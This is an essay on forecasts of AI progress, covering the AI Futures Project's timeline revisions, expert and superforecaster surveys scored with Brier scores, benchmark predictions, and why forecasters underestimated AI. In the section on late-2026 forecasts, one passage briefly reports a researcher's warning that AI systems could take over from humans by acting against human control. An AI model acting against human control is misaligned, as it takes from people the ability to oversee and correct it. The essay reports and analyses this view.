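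In a rough calculation, revising these two numbers brings the date forward by two years. The longest measured horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours in April 2026. If a year's work is 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon was about 12 doublings away, which would take 66 months at the old rate. A one-year horizon was about 10.4 doublings away, which would take 42 months at the new rate. The project's actual model allows the doublings to speed up, so it gives earlier dates than this calculation.

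By August 2026 the forecasters had found methods that depended less on choosing the right horizon. Lifland and colleagues preferred one based on uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20. The method assumes that uplift minus one, the part added by AI, doubles at regular intervals, which he put at 5 months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19:

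log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

The result is May 2028. A fuller model, combined with two other methods and some judgment, gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027, but their dates for a 90% chance were 2030, 2050 and 2070.

These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Deliberate slowdowns by governments or companies would make the dates later, so these forecasts are not directly comparable with ones that allow for slowdowns. The group also raised its estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, and all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

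### Individual forecasts in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues note that by early 2026, some leaders of the main AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Later that year, after METR published its findings about the pace of progress at Anthropic, several well-known commentators outside the companies moved toward short timelines. Mowshowitz collected some of their reactions in November.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that progress is about to become very rapid and that AI systems could take over from humans within 6 to 12 months. This is a warning about what might happen, not a median date for superintelligence. A takeover also requires AI systems to act against human control and succeed. They might do this before they surpass people at every kind of cognitive work, or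 they might never try.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people have gone too far and now expect full superintelligence in 2027. He also reports that many skeptics remain. A collection of reactions to striking news tends to feature people who changed their minds, because those who kept their old dates had less to announce.

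### What a change of date can show

People sometimes argue that the estimated dates will keep moving earlier because they have done so until now, and that the true date must therefore be earlier than the current estimate. This argument depends on how a sensible forecaster revises estimates.

Suppose Dana gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. She thinks that what she learns over the next year is equally likely to raise her estimate to 40% or lower it to 20%. These average to 30%, her present estimate. If she expected next year's estimate to average 35%, she should raise her estimate to 35% today, because she would already have reason to think HLMI that likely. So a forecaster who uses all her information cannot predict which way her estimate will move on average. If an outsider can predict this from information she already has, she is not using that information properly.

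Median dates drift later when time passes without HLMI or any other news. In 2022, AI researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. If 2029 ends without HLMI and nobody has learned anything else, the first 10% of the forecast is ruled out. Half of the remaining 90% is 45%, so the new median is the year in which the old forecast reached 55%, perhaps five years after 2060. Over a single year the drift is only a few months, but it is always toward a later date. When a median moves earlier, news about AI or a change in how the forecaster interprets it must have outweighed the drift.

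The thirteen-year move in 2023 shows that AI researchers saw something they had not expected. But even good forecasters can have one large surprise, and if the researchers took it fully into account, their new date was as likely to be too late as too early. Showing that they were reacting too slowly would require a run of moves in the same direction, each predictable from what they knew before it. The HLMI series has only two moves, and the first was one year.

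Extrapolating these shifts is also risky. Between the last two surveys, the estimated date for HLMI moved about ten years earlier per calendar year. If that rate had continued, the estimated date would have matched the current date around the end of 2025, but HLMI did not arrive then.

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more often, but first in one direction and then in the other. It moved them earlier three times in a row, in April, August and November 2026, which would happen one time in eight if each move were equally likely to go either way. The reasons for these moves are better evidence of slow reaction by the forecasters than the number of moves. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they shortened their estimate of the doubling time in April partly because of new models and partly because of further analysis of data they already had. In principle, they could have done that analysis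 sooner. Mowshowitz argues that people who changed their dates in November, after METR's report, should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress for months. But the companies have an interest in being believed, so it was reasonable to give an outside investigation more weight than their own accounts.

Sarma and colleagues consider the general move toward earlier dates a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. That agreement makes a quirk of one survey's wording an unlikely explanation. But the people who use these methods watch the same AI models and read one another's work. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave some weight to AI company researchers they respect, who kept predicting that AI research would be automated early. In August, Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time for uplift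 than the survey evidence suggested to him, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Considering informed opinion is sensible, and here it moved the date in both directions. It also means that five forecasters who move their dates after the same report may add little evidence beyond the report itself.

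## How past AI forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can check a forecast of superintelligence yet. But many of the people who make such forecasts have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and the result of a mathematics contest, and many of those predictions could be checked by late 2026. If a group underestimated AI progress over one or two years, its dates for AGI may also be too late.

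### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting tournaments usually grade a yes-or-no forecast by its Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

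In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted high school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so the forecast scores

(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

If AI had failed, the same forecast would have scored 0.0005.

Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance but announces 0% to sound decisive. She can expect to score 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.30. Announcing 30% would give her a lower, and therefore better, average of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²).

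A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries, so graders average scores over many questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports average tournament scores of 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. Metaculus reports an average of 0.207 for its yes-or-no questions about AI, which is only modestly better than guessing. These averages are only roughly comparable, because questions vary in difficulty and some tournaments use an older formula that doubles every score.

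Brier scores also differ little between small probabilities. A forecaster who gave Olympiad gold a one-in-a-thousand chance would have scored 0.998, only slightly worse than the superforecasters, who thought it 23 times as likely. For unlikely events, it helps to compare the probabilities themselves.

### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecast came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute graded the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarized the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to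 AI achievements that later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The figures for the three benchmarks are presumably the probabilities forecasters gave to AI scoring at least as high as it did. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many such questions. Both groups' averages were well below that, and the superforecasters' average was lower. However, general progress in language models raised all three scores, so the three results are closer to one surprise than to three separate ones.

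Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

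Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Pooling the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend formula. The test was easy for the formulas because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so their success does not show that extending a trend would have predicted Olympiad gold.

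The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants with more accurate short-term forecasts held different views about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Every correlation was close to zero, so a participant's short-term record was little help in deciding whose view of the rest of the century to trust.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in 2021 and 2022. The forecasters in both contests expected too little progress on benchmarks, and AI experts expected even less. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the experts expected more progress than the forecasters did.

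The same review says AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts for 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers with what had happened six years later, and concludes that the researchers got the overall pace "just right". By then, AI could write high school essays but couldn't fold laundry. The evidence that forecasts systematically underestimated AI progress comes mostly from benchmarks and from the years since 2021.

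### LEAP's forecasts so far

Most of the questions put to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) are about 2027 or later, but AI has already passed or come close to passing several of the panel's forecasts.

| Measure | Group and date of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts, mid-2025 | 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Experts, late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
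| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of original problems that would take a mathematician hours or days to solve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. The median member of the public expected a score of 50% by then. Todd, who is on the panel, predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most.

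The FrontierMath scores are not perfectly comparable over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If some of those errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong, part of the later rise came from fixing them, which the panelists could not have allowed for in 2025. But AI still solved 94% of the corrected problems, more than four years before the experts' median forecast had it solving three-quarters.

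The coding result is less impressive than it looks because the problem set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the experts' forecast for 2030 soon after they made it. When the panelists answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no model had solved before. Todd gives an even higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems. The experts were clearly too cautious, but it took only a few correct answers to reach their five-year forecast.

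Panelists made their time-horizon forecasts between April 20 and May 11, 2026, starting from a horizon of 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already close to what panelists expected for the end of the year. At a doubling time of four months, the horizon would have passed the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours about two weeks later. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which looked on track in October. The panel's median dates for an eight-hour horizon were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. A six-hour horizon would be less than half a doubling short of eight hours.

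Looking only at forecasts that AI has already passed gives a biased picture. A forecast for 2030 that is too low can be proven wrong in 2026, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until 2030. For example, the median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030, up from about 0.3% in late 2024. Even if those forecasts are far too high, they can't be counted as errors yet. This bias can't explain why AI passed the FrontierMath forecast four years early, but it means the table overstates how often the panel was too cautious.

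### A Millennium Prize problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of that difficulty, and Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054, roughly thirty years away. On September 8, 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced that roughly 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a proof that a computer can check (Linford, 2026, *A Swarm of 10,000 AI Agents Solved Navier-Stokes*).

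A median of thirty years does allow for an early surprise. If the researchers had thought a solution equally likely in every year that the problems remained open, their median would imply a chance of about 4% within 21 months:

1 − 0.5^(1.75 / 29.5) ≈ 0.04

So by this rough estimate, the typical researcher would have given the event odds of about 1 in 25.

The LEAP experts answered a similar question in 2025. They gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The 2027 forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 3% or less for 2027, a quarter gave 20% or more, and nine in ten gave less than 45%. Todd gave 7%, which he now calls "woefully off".

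Some of the low answers partly reflected the Clay Institute's rules for awarding its prizes. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and according to Murphy and colleagues, many panelists thought this made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible whatever AI achieved. The delay can't explain the answers in the December 2024 survey, since two years make little difference to a date thirty years away.

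The panelists had access to conflicting public statements. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving one of the problems and would have the result within "a year or year and a half". In June the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was still "very far away" from making a serious contribution to these problems. Hassabis, unlike the Clay president, had a commercial interest in being believed. But a rival company produced a solution about two months after Hassabis's window ended.

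### A survey that came closer

In early 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress for the publication AI Digest. All the questions concerned the end of 2025, so forecasts that were too high or too low could be checked at the same time. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Latest score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
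| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

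The respondents' forecasts were within a few percent of the actual results on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, somewhat too low on OSWorld, and much too low on Cybench. They overestimated public concern about technology more than threefold. Their largest underestimate was of revenue, which was nearly twice their forecast. This was partly because they started from an out-of-date figure, when the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But revenue also grew 4.8-fold in the following year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

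The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three of these questions had a clear result, and OpenAI raised the rating in all three. The median respondent had given a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical and biological weapons. The average Brier score is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to show much.

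The FrontierMath results show that the progress of 2025 was foreseeable. The AI Digest's median respondent predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Several months later, Todd's optimistic forecast for LEAP was 32% by the end of 2026. The two groups may have been forecasting different kinds of score. One LEAP panelist counted only tests run by Epoch AI, in which the best score was then 19%, compared with the 24% OpenAI reported. But a five-point difference in the starting score cannot explain why one group expected a higher score within a year than the other expected within nearly a year and a half.

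The AI Digest's respondents also expected HLMI unusually soon, but their record on 2025 may not make that forecast more credible. Within the group, Epoch AI found no link between forecasting 2025 accurately and expecting HLMI soon. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores are weak evidence that HLMI is near.

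### Jobs and economic output

Many forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now. The LEAP experts expected no significant loss of blue-collar or service jobs by 2027 or 2030, but they expected white-collar employment to grow only 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with the 6.8% that earlier trends implied. In March 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

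These predictions are about AI doing work, but building AI had already affected economic output in 2025 through heavy spending by companies on data centers and equipment. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American growth in the first half of that year.

Revenue of $100 billion a year is far more than forecasters expected from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is about a third of one percent of American economic output, so it is compatible with a small effect on the economy. Use of AI at work also grew a little faster than expected. According to Todd, most panelists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

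People who expected AGI by 2030 and people who doubted it would come this century mostly agreed that the economy of 2026 would look familiar, so that correct forecast does not distinguish between them. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, made a more testable forecast in May 2025, when he warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period does not end until 2030.

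### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have made some of the boldest dated predictions, and several of the dates have passed. In December 2024, Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass "the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025" (quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute), but it did not. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists two other predictions for 2025 as failures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce.

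By September 2026, the site had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracks, counting one as a success, the Olympiad gold medal, and four as failures. But it selects what it calls the loudest predictions, and people tend to notice a prediction because it is extreme. One of the failures was also much older and came from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, not the head of an AI company. He advised people to stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them.

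Marking a prediction as failed also hides how far off it was, because a milestone AI reaches three months after the deadline counts the same as one it never reaches. Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

It is unclear how to apply this rule to longer predictions, because the short predictions that have come due fit two readings of it. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". If leaders' predictions come true up to a year late whatever their length, this should happen by the end of 2028. If they can take up to three times as long as stated, a prediction for three years ahead could take nine, and this could happen as late as the start of 2034.

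### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario is easier to grade than most leaders' remarks because it includes many numbers. The project calculates the pace of progress by dividing the time a development took in the scenario by the time it actually took. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. The valuation reached $500 billion around October, after six months, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the scenario's pace.

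AI company revenue grew faster than the scenario projected. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Todd notes that by September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the scenario's leading company was earning $38 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the forecast was 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best model reached 74.5%.

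The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got their February 2026 figure of 65% by sorting their predictions into categories and averaging the categories. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they thought less informative than what AI could do.

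Their lowest mark, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. By the end of 2025, they thought the speedup was about what they had originally estimated for April.

Lifland and colleagues left some older predictions out of their August estimate of 70% to 90%. These included benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, and computing power for late 2025, where it had mostly been on schedule. The change since February is therefore only a rough sign that events had sped up.

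The scenario also had qualitative errors. The authors expected China to have merged its AI projects into one national effort by the middle of 2026. This apparently hadn't happened, since they said they would probably have heard about it. They also expected the leading American company to be secure against sophisticated criminal groups by then, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure even against current AI agents. Their worst numerical error was overestimating how much the public would worry about AI, which the AI Digest's respondents did too. But they were about right that AI agents in 2025 would be impressive but unreliable, and that Chinese models would trail the American leaders by about six months, compared with a measured gap of about four.

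The authors grade their own work, which could make them lenient, although they published their figures and pointed out their misses. An outsider also keeps an *AI 2027 Tracker*, which sorts the predictions into six grades such as "ahead" and "behind". The tracker is only partly independent, because its maintainer uses the authors' own grading as one of his reference points.

Assessments of forecasts that predict rapid AI progress can also go out of date quickly. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard*, which assesses a 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, judged in June 2026 that AI revenue was well behind the essay's figure of about $100 billion a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that figure by July.

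### Which group did best

In October 2026, Todd ranked the groups by how accurately they had forecast the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. His own forecasts had mostly been too slow, though his prediction that the leading companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 now looks too high.

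The ranking is Todd's judgment, since the groups did not answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that a plain Brier score favors whoever gets the easier questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty when it compares people with AI systems. Most company leaders' forecasts can't be scored even this way, because they give dates in interviews and seldom attach probabilities.

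The differences between groups are also less consistent than a ranking suggests. Experts did worse than forecasters in Steinhardt's contests but better in the 2022 tournament. On time horizons in the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did.

The choice of questions also affected the result. LEAP's organizers and the AI Digest both asked about benchmarks on which AI scored badly at the time, and AI companies work hard to raise such scores. About half of the AI Digest's questions concerned skills useful for AI research, because its survey was meant to track the view of the future behind *AI 2027*. Forecasters might have underestimated progress less, or not at all, if the questions had been mainly about household robots or new medicines. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, then chose which of these forecasts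 to discuss.

His review also covers a period of unusually fast progress, when people who habitually expect a lot from technology will rank well even if they can't tell a fast year from a slow one. The same habit made the climate experts of 2022 rank below the superforecasters. Predictions about AGI itself will test the groups more directly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. Amodei's prediction can be checked sooner because its deadline is 2027.

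## Why forecasters underestimated AI and what that implies for superintelligence

Todd says his forecasts were too low because he read benchmark scores on the wrong scale and half expected a burst of fast progress to fade. Superforecasters probably made another mistake, relying on how often similar events had happened in the past. The same mistakes could make experts' dates for AGI or superintelligence too late.

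### Reading scores on a straight line

Benchmark scores hide much of a model's improvement because they can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a bad model and a much worse one can both score 0%. The score starts to climb when a model's ability approaches the difficulty of the questions, and it levels off near 100%, so steady improvement produces an S-shaped curve.

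Epoch AI fits a curve of this kind to each benchmark in its Capabilities Index, which combines the scores from many benchmarks into one measure of ability. If p is the share of questions a model gets right, the curve has the form

log [p / (1 − p)] = slope × (ability − difficulty)

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the log-odds also rise by a constant amount, and the ratio grows by a constant factor.

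If a score rises from 5% to 20% in a year, a straight-line projection puts it at 35% the next year. But the ratio of right answers to wrong ones rose from 1:19 to 1:4, a 4.75-fold increase. If the ratio keeps growing by that factor each year, it reaches 1.19:1 the next year, a score of 54%, and 5.64:1 the year after, a score of 85%.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
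| Straight line | 5% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Steady rise in log-odds | 5% | 20% | 54% | 85% |

Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first step as only two points of progress will expect a hard benchmark to remain unsolved for many years.

Forecasting benchmark scores with a straight line instead of an S-curve causes the most error while scores are low, because the middle of the curve is nearly straight. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own tests gave 18.7% for OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, and 40.7% for the best model at the end of 2025. Extending that year's progress to September 2026 gives about 57% with a straight line and 61% with an S-curve, which is linear in log-odds. The actual score was 94%. Corrections to faulty problems may explain part of the difference, but even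 a forecaster who used the S-curve would have expected much less progress.

Forecasters can also rely too much on past trends in benchmark scores. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified would soon approach the maximum because benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start climbing. The median forecast for that benchmark proved too high.

### Expecting a fast trend to fade

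According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

It was reasonable to expect a return to the old pace, because an unusually fast year is often partly due to luck, which may not repeat. But that expectation should be weaker when the speed-up has a lasting cause. The likely cause here was reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Companies trained them with more reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, and gave them more computing power to use on each question.

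Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to early data and tested how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures of ability, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The analysis appeared in April 2026, so forecasters a year earlier had much less evidence to work with.

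Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, describes her own forecasting error in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours at 50% success. At the average doubling rate since 2019, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours to account for a faster recent trend, and gave a 20% chance that the time horizon would exceed about 40 hours.

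However, the horizon had been doubling about every four months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would reach about 48 hours (5 × 2^(13/4)) in the 13 months from the release of the five-hour model to the end of 2026. So Cotra had given less than a 20% chance to the recent trend continuing. In February METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and she raised her own guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test Opus 4.6, so its estimate was very rough, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, and it may never be possible to score Cotra's original forecast properly.

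### Using base rates from slower subjects

Superforecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. This works well in politics because political institutions usually change slowly. For example, a forecaster can estimate whether a president will leave office this year by counting how often presidents have done so in the past.

For AI, a base rate can describe a world that no longer exists. Mathematicians solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in the 25 years after the list appeared. At that rate, the chance of another solution within two and a half years is about 10%:

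1 − (24/25)^2.5 ≈ 0.10

In 2025, the LEAP experts' median forecast was also a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by 2027. The match may be a coincidence, but the method doesn't account for how many AI agents can work on a problem. The rate came from a few human mathematicians working on each problem, while OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents to work on one.

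The same method gives very low probabilities for the more dramatic possible effects of superintelligence. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.35% that world energy use would double within a single year before 2045, and many cited the low base rate of such jumps. But anything unprecedented has a low base rate, so forecasters can't use it to distinguish an impossible event from one whose causes have only recently appeared.

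Base rates can help forecast AI if the forecaster chooses the right one. The usual yearly improvement in AI models is itself a kind of base rate, and in early 2026 it would have given better forecasts than the panelists did.

### From short-range errors to long-range dates

Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel in spring 2026 suggest that experts expect a slowdown over longer periods too. The median expert expected the time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one about every seven months, which was roughly the pace before mid-2024. The median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implies another 1.2 doublings over at least three years, or more than two years per doubling.

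Together, the two medians imply that progress would first return to its old pace and then slow to about a quarter of that or less. They come from separate questions, so few panelists may have held exactly this view. But if the experts expected such a slowdown in software, where AI companies have concentrated their efforts, they may have expected one elsewhere too, which would help explain why the same panel forecast AGI for 2050.

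The long list of benchmarks on which AI beat the forecasts is much weaker evidence than its length suggests, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks in different subjects. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated 39 AI models like people taking a set of mental tests and also found strong correlations among 14 benchmarks.

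A standard formula converts n correlated measurements into an equivalent number of independent ones, where r is the correlation between them:

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones. That correlation is between models' scores, and forecast errors may be more or less correlated. Still, if reasoning models caused most of the surprises, forecasters underestimated progress on every benchmark because they missed one development.

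Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number per model accounts well for its scores on 39 benchmarks. If that number reflects general ability, forecasters who underestimated progress on many benchmarks made one mistake, which was underestimating how fast general ability would improve. That mistake may still matter for forecasts of AGI and superintelligence, because both depend on general ability.

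The number may instead reflect how closely a benchmark resembles what companies train their models to do. The three Epoch AI measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and training can reward correct ones. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and progress on it showed no acceleration. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would have been hard to detect.

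The scale is also open to question. Going from a 50% chance of outscoring someone on a mathematics test to 73% and then 88% is two equal steps in log-odds. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, notes that this doesn't mean gaining two equal units of mathematical ability. A straight line on such a scale is useful for predicting scores, but doesn't show how much of the distance to superintelligence remains.

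Forecasters also disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. The machine learning problems in RE-Bench, for instance, have clear feedback and rarely require working on several tasks at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Forecasters who expect AGI late because of this gap between benchmarks and real work can keep that view no matter how many scores surprise them.

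AI's progress in mathematics partly answers this objection. Todd had given AI a low chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. FrontierMath tests the former, and AI went on to do both within months. In mathematics, at least, the benchmark was a good sign of ability to do original work. But proofs are unusually easy to check, so the result is weaker evidence that AI can run a business or choose which experiments to do.

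Forecasts of employment and economic output, though not of revenue, were much more accurate than forecasts of benchmark scores. This is further evidence that forecasters don't underestimate everything about AI. But economic effects can lag far behind a new capability, so we can learn little from accurate economic forecasts about when superintelligence will first exist.

### What a good short-range record is worth

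Epoch AI found that, in AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 were about as accurate in their 2025 forecasts as those who expected it later. Even if near-term accuracy carries over to AGI, then, these results don't show which group's dates to adopt.

But this comparison could hardly have shown much, because 90% of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040. It was mostly between people who expected HLMI within five years and people who expected it within 15, so it provides almost no evidence about people who expect it in 2080. The respondents also came largely from AI Digest's newsletter and followers on X, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

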